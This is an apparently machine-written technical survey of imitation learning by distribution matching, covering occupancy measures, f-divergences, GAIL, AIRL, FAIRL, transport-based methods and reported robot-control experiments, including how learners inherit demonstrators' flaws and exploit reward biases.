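# Imitation by matching outcome distributions, and what the learner inherits from its demonstrators

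## Demonstrations as a target distribution

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a skill from recordings of a person or another program performing it. The person may be driving a car, for example, or moving a robot's arm by hand. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error against a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour with a number. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu note in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) that it is often too hard to optimise such a rule, or impossible to write one that captures what people want. Imitation learning uses demonstrations instead of a reward function. The literature usually calls the person or program recorded the expert, but demonstrator is more neutral and fits better when the recorded behaviour has flaws. The agent that trains on the recordings is the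 learner.

The simplest way to use the recordings is to copy the demonstrator's actions. A second family of methods trains the learner to reach the same situations as the demonstrator, equally often. The recordings serve as a target distribution, and training brings the learner's own distribution close to it. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the best-known of these methods, which pits the learner against a classifier trained to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's. The target distribution includes everything the demonstrators did, in the proportions in which they did it, so it also includes their mistakes, without marking them as mistakes.

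### Policies and the situations they lead to

A state is a description of the agent's situation at one moment: where a robot stands, say, how fast it moves and what it carries. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each state s. To see which situations a policy leads to, imagine running it infinitely many times and counting. The frequency of each state is the policy's state marginal. The frequency of each pair of state and action is its occupancy measure. Most work discounts later visits by a factor γ between 0 and 1, and with that discount Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, define the two as

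ρ(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

ρ(s, a) = ρ(s) π(a | s)

where P(sₜ = s | π) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t. The factor (1 − γ) makes the weights sum to one. With γ = 0.9, a visit at the very start has weight 0.1 and a visit ten steps later about 0.035. (Ho and Ermon leave the factor out, which changes the scale and nothing else.)

Not every distribution over pairs is an occupancy measure. The weight on a state has to equal the weight that arrives there, either from the starting distribution p₀ or from the pairs that come before it:

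Σₐ ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′)

with the last sum running over all preceding pairs (s′, a′). If a target breaks this balance, no policy can reach it exactly. If a target satisfies it, exactly one policy does, and dividing ρ(s, a) by the total weight on s recovers that policy. So a full match of occupancy measures amounts to recovering what the demonstrator does in every state the demonstrator visits. A match of state marginals is weaker. Where two actions lead to the same next state, policies that differ only in the choice between them have the same state marginal.

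These distributions depend on the environment as well as the policy. The same policy will visit different states if the floor is slippery. *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (2025) therefore minimises the worst-case imitation loss over a set of environments around the recorded one.

Copying actions and matching visited states differ in how they handle the learner's errors. Behavioural cloning, the standard form of copying, maximises the average of log π(a | s) over the recorded pairs, so its loss covers only states the demonstrator reached. One wrong action can carry the learner to a state with no recordings, where its next action is close to a guess, and the errors compound, as Burnwal and colleagues describe. Distribution matching minimises a divergence between the learner's own visits and the recorded ones, so straying from the recorded states itself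 raises the loss. *DexDICE* (2026) presents this as the usual remedy for the drift. With a perfect fit, both approaches recover the demonstrator's policy. Ghasemipour and colleagues identify the state marginal, which cloning never explicitly matches, as the main difference. Distribution matching also requires the learner's own distribution during training, obtained either by letting the learner act or by estimating it from other data.

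Demonstrations sometimes include no actions to copy. *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with a generator that turns noise into data in many small steps. The only examples are finished samples and noisier versions of them. These are states, so the method matches only the state marginal.

### Measuring the distance

Suppose demonstrators steer a delivery robot by remote control. Their runs end on time without contact with probability 0.6, late without contact with probability 0.3, and in a collision with probability 0.1. If training matches only the probabilities of these three outcomes, the target distribution p* is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The learner has its own distribution ρ over the same outcomes.

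Most methods in this family measure the gap with an f-divergence, which *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) treats as a common frame for them. Take a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and compute

D(p*‖ρ) = Σₓ ρ(x) f( p*(x) / ρ(x) )

If the two distributions agree, every ratio is 1 and the sum is zero. Different choices of f give different penalties for the same mismatch. The choice f(u) = u log u gives the forward KL (KL stands for Kullback and Leibler, who introduced it in 1951), and f(u) = −log u gives the reverse KL:

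forward: KL(p*‖ρ) = Σₓ p*(x) log( p*(x) / ρ(x) )

reverse: KL(ρ‖p*) = Σₓ ρ(x) log( ρ(x) / p*(x) )

The forward KL averages over the target's outcomes, so it penalises the learner for missing any of them. The reverse KL averages over the learner's outcomes and penalises it for producing ones that have little probability under the target. Suppose a learner finishes on time in 70% of runs, late in 30%, and never collides. Its reverse KL from the target is about 0.11 (with natural logarithms), but its forward KL is infinite because the target contains collisions and the learner produces none. A learner that sometimes rolls down the stairs, which no demonstrator ever did, has an infinite reverse KL. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, used in Ho and Ermon's method, belongs to the same family and treats the two distributions symmetrically. The choice of divergence affects what a learner with limited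 data or ability does, but all of them reach zero at the same point, ρ = p*.

### Matching is not maximising

The reverse KL has a second reading that brings out how matching differs from the pursuit of a reward. Splitting the logarithm gives

KL(ρ‖p*) = Σₓ ρ(x) log ρ(x) − Σₓ ρ(x) log p*(x)

The first sum is minus the entropy H(ρ), which measures how spread out the learner's behaviour is. Minimising the divergence is therefore the same as maximising

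Σₓ ρ(x) log p*(x) + H(ρ)

The first term looks like an expected reward, with log p*(x) as the reward for outcome x, so the learner scores well for doing what the demonstrators often did. The second term favours variety. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) sums up the two terms as "optimize a function but don't be too confident."

For the robot, the two terms come out as follows for three possible learners.

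| Learner (on time, late, collision) | Expected log p* | Entropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | −0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| No collisions (0.7, 0.3, 0) | −0.72 | 0.61 | −0.11 |
| Always on time (1, 0, 0) | −0.51 | 0 | −0.51 |

The exact match has the highest sum. Without the entropy column, the order reverses and the learner that is always on time comes first. This is because expected log p* is a weighted average of fixed numbers, one per outcome, and the learner chooses the weights. An average can't exceed its largest entry, so the learner maximizes it by putting all the weight on the most probable outcome under p*. Only the entropy term rewards spreading the weight across outcomes.

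The entropy term looks like a nuisance in this example only because the most probable outcome happens to be the best one. If the demonstrators had been late in 60% of runs and on time in 30%, the learner without the entropy term would be late every time, because the log-probability it maximizes measures how common an outcome is rather than how good it is.

Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, give the two objectives names. An evidence objective maximises the expected log-probability of outcomes under a desired distribution; a divergence objective minimises the reverse KL to it. Each can be rewritten in terms of the other, and the evidence objective turns out to be

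Σₓ ρ(x) log p*(x) = −KL(ρ‖p*) − H(ρ)

so an agent that maximises it moves towards the target and at the same time narrows its own behaviour. In a small simulation they took a desired distribution with two humps, centred at 1 and 4, and fitted a flexible two-humped distribution to it under each objective. The divergence objective reproduced the curve almost exactly. The evidence objective collapsed to an extremely sharp spike at the mode.

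The same arithmetic applies to an ordinary reward r. Any reward defines a Boltzmann distribution, in which outcome x has probability proportional to exp(r(x)). *TMPO* (2026) derives that expected reward equals minus the reverse KL to this distribution, minus the learner's entropy, plus a constant. Reward maximisation thus pushes entropy down. Hafner and colleagues find that divergence minimisation becomes plain reward maximisation when the target is exp(r(x)) multiplied by the learner's own current distribution. The learner's log-probability then appears on both sides of the divergence and cancels, which removes the entropy term. Because this target changes whenever the learner does, a reward maximiser has no fixed distribution to match.

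Matching a target distribution is the same as maximising reward when the target is a point mass on the highest-value outcome. A Boltzmann target, which is proportional to the exponential of each outcome's value divided by a temperature α, approaches this limit as α goes to zero. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) equates standard reinforcement learning with minimising a reverse KL in this limit. If the robot's outcomes have values of 1 for on time, 0.5 for late and −5 for a collision, the target at α = 1 is roughly 62% on time, 38% late and 0.15% collisions. At α = 0.25 it is 88% on time and 12% late, with almost no collisions. A set of human demonstrations almost never concentrates entirely on one outcome.

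*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how far this narrowing goes. It considers an agent that picks an outcome directly and receives that outcome's reward, with no intermediate states and no difficulty in exploring. Even in this simple setting, maximising expected reward drives the probabilities of different outcomes steadily apart until only a small subset remains. The objective itself therefore causes the collapse, and better exploration would not fix it. If the reward captures what people want, though, the collapse can be desirable, as when a robot always arrives on time.

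People do not always maximise reward either. When one option gives a reward 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, many experimental subjects choose the second in about a tenth of trials, a habit psychologists call probability matching. This earns a reward in 82% of trials (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), against 90% for always choosing the better option. Millidge and colleagues argue that a divergence objective produces this habit, and that the extra exploration may be worth the lost reward when the environment keeps changing. A learner that matches demonstrations does probability matching by construction. Copying the variation in the demonstrations is worthwhile if the demonstrators varied their behaviour deliberately, but not if the variation came from clumsiness.

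### What an exact match carries over

Ho and Ermon use a fact about occupancy measures on which much of the later argument rests. The expected discounted reward of a policy is, up to the constant 1/(1 − γ), a sum over its occupancy measure:

V(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a)

If the learner's distribution over states and actions, ρ, exactly matches the demonstrator's, p*, then the two have the same expected value under any reward r(s, a). The learner's expected value minus the demonstrator's is Σ (ρ(s, a) − p*(s, a)) r(s, a), and an exact match makes every bracket zero. The result therefore holds even if no one knows the reward or agrees on one.

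In the robot example, if a run on time is worth 1, a late run 0.5 and a collision −5, the demonstrators average 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.25. A learner that matches their outcome distribution exactly also averages 0.25, and it inherits their 10% collision rate. If a collision is worth −10 instead, both average −0.25. No choice of values makes the learner's average better or worse than the demonstrators', because each outcome is equally frequent for both.

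One argument for matching the demonstrator exactly is that no other policy does at least as well as the demonstrator under every possible reward. If ρ differs from p* anywhere, some outcome is rarer for the learner than for the demonstrator, and the learner will score lower under a reward given only for that outcome. The learner that never collides averages 0.85 on the values above, far more than the demonstrator's 0.25, but it would do worse under a reward for collisions. Such a reward is absurd, but matching includes no information that would rule it out. Apprenticeship learning, an older approach, adds such information by restricting the rewards to a chosen class and looking for a policy that does at least as well as the demonstrator on all of them. Ho and Ermon point out that if the class leaves out the demonstrator's real reward, this approach doesn't guarantee imitation.

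The equality covers only the matched variables. In the example, the divergence includes only the three outcomes, so a learner can match them perfectly and still scrape every door frame or use twice the battery. The equality also describes averages over the whole pool of demonstrators. If every operator contributes the same number of runs, nine who never collide and one who always does produce the same target as ten who each collide in one run out of ten. In both cases the learner ends up with a single policy that collides in 10% of runs, although no operator in the first group collides at that rate.

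The learner never sees p* itself, only a finite set of recordings. If demonstrators collide in one run out of ten, twenty runs have about a 12% chance of containing no collisions, so by luck a flaw may be missing from the target or appear at twice its true rate. The problem becomes severe when there are many states. Most state-action pairs never occur in the recordings, and matching them exactly would require the learner to avoid those pairs merely because the data is limited. Ho and Ermon call exact matching impractical for this reason and replace it with a smooth penalty on the mismatch.

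Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, note that people are often confused about how an agent trained to mimic an expert could outperform that expert. In general, the agent is not designed to do so. The exceptions in the paper add another mechanism to imitation, such as ranking the demonstrations from worse to better.

A robot that matches the demonstrator inexactly can perform better or worse than the demonstrator, but performing better does not necessarily give it a lower divergence. For example, one robot might collide in 11% of runs and be on time in 59%, while another collides in 9% and is on time in 61%. Both are late in the remaining 30%. Their average values are 0.19 and 0.31, and their reverse KLs from the target are about 0.00057 and 0.00060, so the robot with more collisions counts as the slightly better imitation.

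## Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon arrived at distribution matching through inverse reinforcement learning, an older approach with two stages. The first stage searches for a reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour would be optimal, and the second trains a policy on that reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. The search is slow because judging each candidate reward means finding the best policy under it, which itself requires reinforcement learning. Ho and Ermon found that they could characterise the policy produced by the two stages without the reward. They used this result to develop generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which skips the search.

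### From a reward function to a matched distribution

Write c(s, a) for the cost of taking action a in state s, where a cost is a reward with its sign reversed. Inverse reinforcement learning solves

max over c, min over π: Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a) − Σ p*(s, a) c(s, a) − H(π) − ψ(c)

Here ρ is the occupancy measure of the policy π and p* is the demonstrator's. The inner minimum finds the policy that does best under the cost c, with a bonus H(π) for choosing actions randomly. The outer maximum finds the cost under which this best policy compares badly with the demonstrator. The last term, ψ(c), penalizes the cost function so that a search over all possible functions doesn't overfit a small set of recordings.

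The whole expression is convex in ρ and concave in c, so the maximum and minimum can trade places without changing the solution. With the policy on the outside, the terms that involve c form a single quantity:

ψ*(ρ − p*) = max over c: Σ (ρ(s, a) − p*(s, a)) c(s, a) − ψ(c)

Inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning produces the policy that minimises ψ*(ρ − p*) − H(π), where ψ* is the convex conjugate of ψ. The two stages therefore amount to matching occupancy measures, with ψ* as the penalty for a mismatch. Each choice of ψ defines a different imitation method.

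If ψ is constant, every cost function is equally admissible. The cost of any state-action pair that the learner visits too often can then be arbitrarily large, so only an exact match avoids an infinite penalty. Apprenticeship learning corresponds to a ψ that is zero for costs built from a few hand-picked features and infinite for all others. It works in large environments but compares only the averages of those features.

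Ho and Ermon wanted a penalty that works in large environments and still has its minimum at a full match. Their ψ admits any cost function that is negative everywhere, and averages a simple expression over the demonstrator's data:

ψ(c) = Σ p*(s, a) [ −c(s, a) − log(1 − exp c(s, a)) ]

Now replace c by log(1 − D), where D(s, a) lies between 0 and 1. Most terms cancel, which leaves

ψ*(ρ − p*) = max over D: Σ p*(s, a) log D(s, a) + Σ ρ(s, a) log(1 − D(s, a))

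This is the standard score for a classifier that sees pairs from both sources and outputs the probability D that a pair came from the demonstrator. (Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way round, so D and 1 − D are swapped in their formulas.) The best possible classifier outputs D = p* / (p* + ρ), and its score, up to a constant, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures. This divergence is larger when the classifier can separate learner from demonstrator more reliably.

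### The training loop

The algorithm is based on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. In GAIL, the policy replaces the image generator. Training begins with a random policy and repeats four steps.

1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs it visits, 50,000 per round in the harder tasks.
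2. Adjust the discriminator by one gradient step, so that D rises on the demonstrator's pairs and falls on the learner's.
3. Give each of the learner's pairs the reward −log(1 − D(s, a)), which is high wherever the pair looks like the demonstrator's.
4. Update the policy by one step of reinforcement learning on these rewards.

Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) for the last step because the reward estimates are noisy and TRPO limits how far the policy can move in each update. GAIL needs reinforcement learning because a policy's actions affect later states through the environment, and GAIL has no model of the environment to differentiate. An image generator doesn't need it, because the discriminator's gradient shows directly how to change each pixel.

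With the best possible discriminator, the reward equals log(1 + p*/ρ), so it is highest for the outcome the learner produces least often relative to the demonstrators. In the previous section's delivery robot example, the demonstrators were on time in 60% of runs, late in 30% and in a collision in 10%. Suppose the learner's shares during training are 68%, 30% and 2%. An on-time run then gets a reward of 0.63, a late run 0.69 and a collision 1.79. The policy updates will make collisions more frequent until they reach 10%, when all three outcomes get a reward of 0.69.

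### What the experiments showed

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. Three were small, classic problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. In the other six, the MuJoCo physics simulator modelled a reaching arm and various walking or running bodies. The largest was a humanoid with 376 numbers in its state and 17 in each action. The demonstrators were policies trained with TRPO on each task's true reward. The learner received between 1 and 25 recordings, or 80 to 240 for the humanoid, each thinned to about 50 state-action pairs.

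The baselines were behavioural cloning and two forms of apprenticeship learning, feature expectation matching (FEM) and a game-theoretic variant (GTAL). Average scores with the fewest recordings were as follows.

| Task (recordings) | Cloning | FEM | GTAL | GAIL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (4) | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Hopper (4) | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
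| Walker (4) | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Ant (4) | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid (80) | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 | 9,575 |

GAIL reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance in almost every setting. The exception was Reacher, the arm task, where cloning needed fewer recordings. With four recordings, cloning scored −11 and GAIL scored −67, which was worse than the −43 scored by random actions.

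Part of GAIL's lead comes from the thinning of the recordings. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) note in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that cloning is competitive when the recordings are complete. GAIL also needs a great deal of practice. The humanoid run used 75 million state-action pairs, and Ho and Ermon say that GAIL generally needs about as much practice as TRPO needed to train the demonstrators from the true reward. Kostrikov and colleagues cut this amount roughly tenfold by reusing data from earlier rounds. Their discriminator compares the demonstrator with a mixture of all the learner's past policies instead of the current one. In theory, this mixture needs a correction, but they left it out because training worked well without it.

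All these demonstrators were competent and consistent, so we can learn little from the experiments about how GAIL copes with flaws (a later section covers people's recordings). The humanoid is a partial exception. Its demonstrator's scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1,751, while a learner with 240 recordings averaged 10,362 with a standard deviation of only 61. The demonstrator may have sometimes fallen while the learner hardly ever did, whereas an exact match would have reproduced the falls.

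### Too few recordings for an exact match

Ho and Ermon warn that a policy that exactly matched a finite sample could never visit a state-action pair missing from the recordings. This warning applies fully to these tasks. Four Hopper recordings contain about 200 pairs, each a list of 14 numbers, and a policy with any randomness will almost never produce one of those lists exactly.

The Jensen-Shannon penalty for a mismatch is finite, whereas a constant ψ makes the penalty infinite. The optimum is still an exact match with whatever sample the method receives. If D could be any function, the best discriminator would output 1 on the 200 recorded pairs and 0 everywhere else. The learner would then receive no reward whatever it did, and would have no indication of how to improve.

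GAIL avoids this because its discriminator is a small neural network, with two layers of 100 units, that takes one gradient step per round. Such a network can't isolate single points, because it gives similar outputs for similar inputs. A high score on a recorded pair therefore spreads to the pairs around it, and the learner in effect matches a blurred version of the recordings. The blur is set only indirectly, by the network's size, how long it trains and how the designers encode the state. When a state is a list of joint angles and speeds, neighbouring numbers usually mean similar postures, so the blur is mostly harmless. It can be more harmful with camera images, because two images can be close in every pixel while one shows a block in the gripper and the other shows it on the table.

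### Incidental features

A discriminator uses any difference it finds between the demonstrator's data and the learner's, even one irrelevant to the task. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms from camera images, using 100 human demonstrations per task. GAIL learned to lift a red block but failed when two irrelevant blocks were also on the table. The discriminator had reached perfect accuracy by memorising where the blocks lay at the start of each of the 100 recordings. The learner's episodes began with new arrangements, so the discriminator could recognise its images from the first frame, regardless of what the arm did.

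Two checks support this explanation. Performance rose sharply when the learner's training episodes started from the recorded arrangements, so the discriminator could no longer use positions to tell the sources apart. Żołna and colleagues also collected 25 more demonstrations and ran the discriminator on them. It classified these as the learner's, while its outputs on the original demonstrations approached 1.

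The problem gets worse as the learner improves. Early in training, the arm misses the block, and the discriminator can use those misses to tell it apart from the demonstrators. Once the arm lifts the block as a person would, only incidental differences remain, and the reward stops reflecting the task. Smoothing the discriminator further doesn't solve this, because it has to detect block positions in the image to recognise a lift.

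If the learner can't influence the incidental feature, as with the starting positions, the reward becomes uninformative. A feature the learner can control becomes an extra goal, and the policy can end up resembling the demonstrations only in that feature. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) describes this second outcome, in which the learner converges on states that may not amount to meaningful behaviour. It proposes a penalty to steer the discriminator towards features that still distinguish the demonstrations from the learner's behaviour outside the training data.

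Żołna and colleagues' own fix, TRAIL, relies on examples that contain no task behaviour. They take the first ten frames of each demonstration and each learner episode. The arm has hardly moved in these frames, so any difference between the two sets must be irrelevant to the task. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, TRAIL reverses the discriminator's training objective on them, so that it unlearns the cue. The designers don't have to list the irrelevant features, but they have to know which frames come before the task begins, and the demonstrations alone don't contain that information.

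TRAIL also ends the learner's episodes once the discriminator's score has stayed above the episode's median for ten steps. Successful frames then remain rare in the learner's data, so the discriminator continues to associate them with the demonstrators. On the task with extra blocks, where the maximum score is 200, GAIL with this early stopping reached about 30 and full TRAIL reached about 180. Both used random distortions of the training images. Without the distortions, TRAIL fell to about 10, so the constraint on early frames is not enough by itself.

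TRAIL outscored the human demonstrators on this task, probably in part because of early stopping. The score counts the time steps during which the block is up. Because the discriminator receives few examples of the learner's successes, a raised block earns a high reward however often the learner raises it. The learner can therefore succeed more often than the demonstrators without losing reward, so this is no longer strict distribution matching.

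A recent test suggests how easily such cues can arise. Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, applied GAIL to a tabletop game in which two players steer magnetic pegs to knock a ball into the opponent's goal. The learner played poorly and drifted passively towards the centre. The demonstrator's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, but the learner, whose limit was 1.0, commanded exactly that speed in 99.65% of steps. Sohm and colleagues caution that the discriminator may have separated the two by speed alone. Its accuracy of only 55 to 60% is some evidence against this, since speed would have identified nearly every step. But they paused the discriminator's training whenever it recognised the learner too well, which may have kept its accuracy low.

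### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

GAIL's reward −log(1 − D) is never negative. This is harmless in Ho and Ermon's theory, where episodes never end, because adding a constant to the reward raises every policy's discounted total by the same amount. In practice, episodes end when a robot falls over or reaches its goal, and the usual implementations count all later reward as zero. The learner can then collect more reward by prolonging the episode.

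Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the effect with three states. The demonstrator moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. The learner currently steps back from 2 to 1 once before finishing. The best discriminator outputs 1/2 for the move from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the move to the goal, and 0 for the step back, which the demonstrator never takes. The corresponding rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route earns 1.78 in total and the route with the detour earns 2.44, so the learner earns more by taking the detour than by imitating the demonstrator, even though the discriminator is optimal.

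A common alternative, log D, is never positive, so the learner can gain by ending the episode early, for example by falling over. Combining the two formulas as log D − log(1 − D) gives a reward that can take either sign. But early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner's behaviour from the demonstrators', so most rewards are negative and the learner again benefits from short episodes.

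Kostrikov and colleagues tested how much this matters by removing the demonstrations. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every pair, so the learner earned the same positive reward at each step. They then trained it on Hopper, a one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. It scored around 1,000, which was about a third of the demonstrator's score and higher than that of behavioural cloning. Some of GAIL's success on such tasks therefore comes from a built-in bias towards staying upright, which suits those tasks. The same bias may have helped the humanoid learner outscore its demonstrator.

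The preference does harm when a task should be finished quickly. In one of two further tasks, a simulated arm had to reach a block in as few steps as possible, and in the other it had to push one block next to another. The learner failed completely when trained on 600 human demonstrations with the always-positive reward.

The remedy is to add an extra state that both demonstrator and learner enter after the last step of an episode and never leave. The discriminator learns a reward for this state as it does for any other. If the demonstrator finishes quickly, it spends more time in this state than a slower learner does, so finishing is highly rewarded. When the learner fully matches the demonstrator, every step has the same reward, before and after the end, so changing the length of the episode brings no advantage. With this change, the arm learned both tasks quickly.

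Another way to avoid the problem is to give all episodes the same length. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* does this for its MuJoCo tasks, with 1,000 steps per episode, but not for a set of small arcade games, where fixed lengths hurt performance considerably. The paper mainly studies the reward formula. A language model proposed formulas as short programs, and the researchers trained a policy with each and kept those that brought the learner's visits closest to the demonstrator's. The winning formula outperformed GAIL's on tasks outside the search. However, the search allows formulas that correspond to no f-divergence, so theory no longer shows that training converges to a match.

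### Transport distances in place of the discriminator

Early in training, the learner often visits states that no demonstrator ever reached. A discriminator can then tell the learner's states from the demonstrators' almost perfectly, so its output flattens out and gives the learner little direction. Burnwal and colleagues report that using a diffusion model as the discriminator gave a steadier and more informative reward. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) surveys a more thorough change, which replaces the Jensen-Shannon divergence with a measure of distance.

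Optimal transport treats the two distributions as piles of sand and computes the least work needed to reshape one into the other, where the work depends on how much sand has to move and how far. Suppose the learner is always at point x and the demonstrator is always at a different point y. The transport distance is then the distance from x to y, so it shrinks as the learner gets closer to the demonstrator, whereas the Jensen-Shannon divergence stays at its maximum however close the two points are.

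The best-known version, the Wasserstein-1 distance, also has a form that resembles GAIL's objective:

W(p*, ρ) = max over f: Σ p*(s, a) f(s, a) − Σ ρ(s, a) f(s, a)

The maximum runs over functions f whose values at any two points differ by no more than the distance between the points. Wasserstein adversarial imitation learning trains a network to serve as f and uses its output as the reward. The method is only as reliable as the technique that limits the network's slope.

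Sinkhorn imitation learning computes a plan that matches the learner's state-action pairs to the demonstrator's, and bases rewards on the distance between matched pairs. Primal Wasserstein imitation learning matches them greedily as the episode proceeds, so it needs no adversarial training, but the reward for a step then depends on which of the demonstrator's pairs earlier steps have used up. Optimal transport reward labelling aligns existing, unscored recordings with a demonstration and scores each step by how well it fits. Any standard algorithm can then train on the scored recordings without further practice.

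All of these methods need a definition of distance, which Zhu and colleagues call the ground cost and treat as a modelling decision. For a robot that moves around a building, two spots on either side of a wall are close in a straight line but may be far apart by the route the robot must travel. GAIL makes a comparable decision implicitly, through which inputs its network treats as similar. Defining the distance explicitly gives designers some control over incidental features, because they can leave out details such as the colour of a gripper. Sinkhorn imitation learning gives up part of that control, since it measures distance between features that a network learns by adversarial training.

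A transport distance still reaches zero only when the distributions agree, so the delivery robot would again end up with collisions in 10% of its runs. Partial transport moves only a chosen fraction of the sand and leaves unmatched the part that would have to move farthest. Zhu and colleagues recommend it for demonstrations that contain outliers or poor behaviour. It will tend to drop the operators' collisions if they happen far from anything the learner does, but will probably keep them if they happen in the middle of otherwise normal runs, a few centimetres from a clean pass.

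## Matching states alone: f-MAX and state marginal matching

GAIL always minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Ghasemipour and colleagues generalised its training loop to other f-divergences and called the result f-MAX. The same loop works when the discriminator receives only states, so recordings don't need to include actions. A designer can even specify the target distribution over states by hand, without any recordings.

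### One loop for many divergences

An f-divergence depends on the ratio p*/ρ, which can't be read off a set of samples. A standard result replaces the ratio with a search over functions T:

D(p*‖ρ) = max over T: Σ p*(s, a) T(s, a) − Σ ρ(s, a) f*(T(s, a))

Here f* is the convex conjugate of f, so f*(t) is the largest value of tu − f(u) over all u. Both sums are averages, so samples from the demonstrator and the learner are enough to estimate them. The best T is f′(p*/ρ), the slope of f at the ratio. f-MAX alternates between training a network T to raise the expression and training the policy to lower it, by reinforcement learning with f*(T(s, a)) as the reward. If T is optimal in every round, the loop converges to an exact match.

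For the reverse KL, f(u) = −log u, so the best T is −ρ/p* and the reward is log p* − log ρ − 1. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine published in 2018, uses the reward log D − log(1 − D), the formula from the previous section that can take either sign. With the best discriminator, D = p*/(p* + ρ), this equals log p* − log ρ. The two rewards differ only by the constant −1, which makes no difference when all episodes have the same length, so AIRL minimises the reverse KL.

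With the forward KL, the reward in f-MAX is p*/ρ, so the learner's average reward is Σ ρ · p*/ρ = Σ p* = 1 for any policy that covers the target. The average reward therefore doesn't show whether the learner is improving. Ghasemipour and colleagues conclude that the policy gets no training signal. This seems too strong, because a policy update holds T fixed, and p*/ρ is still higher for outcomes the learner produces too rarely. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) trained small policies on this same objective in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*.

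Ghasemipour and colleagues instead changed AIRL's reward and called the new method FAIRL. With h = log D − log(1 − D), the reward is

r(s, a) = exp(h(s, a)) · (−h(s, a))

With the best discriminator, this equals (p*/ρ) log(ρ/p*), and its average over the learner's visits is −KL(p*‖ρ). The table adds the AIRL and FAIRL rewards to the previous section's delivery robot example, where the learner collides in 2% of runs and its demonstrators in 10%.

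| Outcome | Target | Learner | GAIL reward | AIRL reward | FAIRL reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.63 | −0.13 | 0.11 |
| Late | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Collision | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.79 | 1.61 | −8.05 |

GAIL and AIRL reward the collisions that the learner needs to match the target. FAIRL penalizes them heavily, so a policy update with this discriminator would move the learner further from the target. FAIRL's average reward equals −KL(p*‖ρ) only if the discriminator adapts to every candidate policy, and it stays fixed during an update. Ghasemipour and colleagues noticed that this reward has an odd shape, being highest where the demonstrator has somewhat less weight than the learner, close to zero where the demonstrator has far less, and sharply negative where the demonstrator has more. They interpret this as making the learner cover the target from the outside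 inwards, and they suspect that it also makes FAIRL harder to tune.

### Why these methods outperform cloning

FAIRL lets Ghasemipour and colleagues separate two explanations for the advantage of adversarial methods over behavioural cloning. Cloning minimises a forward KL between action probabilities, whereas GAIL and AIRL use other divergences. They also match the states that the learner visits, which cloning does not. The full forward KL splits into two parts:

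KL(p*(s, a)‖ρ(s, a)) = KL(p*(s)‖ρ(s)) + Σ p*(s) KL(π*(·|s)‖π(·|s))

where π* is the demonstrator's policy. The last term is cloning's loss, up to a constant. FAIRL's objective therefore has the same direction as cloning's and adds only the mismatch between state marginals. If the direction of the KL were the main reason for cloning's poor results, FAIRL should do poorly too.

They tested this on four simulated bodies with 4, 16 or 32 recorded trajectories, keeping every twentieth step of each. The demonstrators were agents trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that adds a bonus for random actions. The average scores over three random seeds were as follows.

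| Body (trajectories) | Cloning | AIRL | FAIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (4) | −62 | 8,043 | 7,924 |
| HalfCheetah (32) | 872 | 8,347 | 8,302 |
| Ant (4) | 82 | 6,024 | 6,607 |
| Ant (32) | 147 | 5,984 | 6,365 |
| Walker (4) | 1,804 | 3,979 | 4,297 |
| Walker (32) | 726 | 4,433 | 4,807 |
| Hopper (4) | 1,435 | 3,393 | 3,379 |
| Hopper (32) | 2,253 | 3,425 | 3,428 |

With 16 trajectories, FAIRL again does about as well as AIRL and far better than cloning, so the direction of the KL can't explain most of the gap. Another comparison used DAgger, in which the demonstrator labels the states the learner visits with the right action. With 32 trajectories, AIRL and FAIRL came close to DAgger's scores without such labels. This too suggests that cloning does worse because the learner drifts into states missing from the demonstrations.

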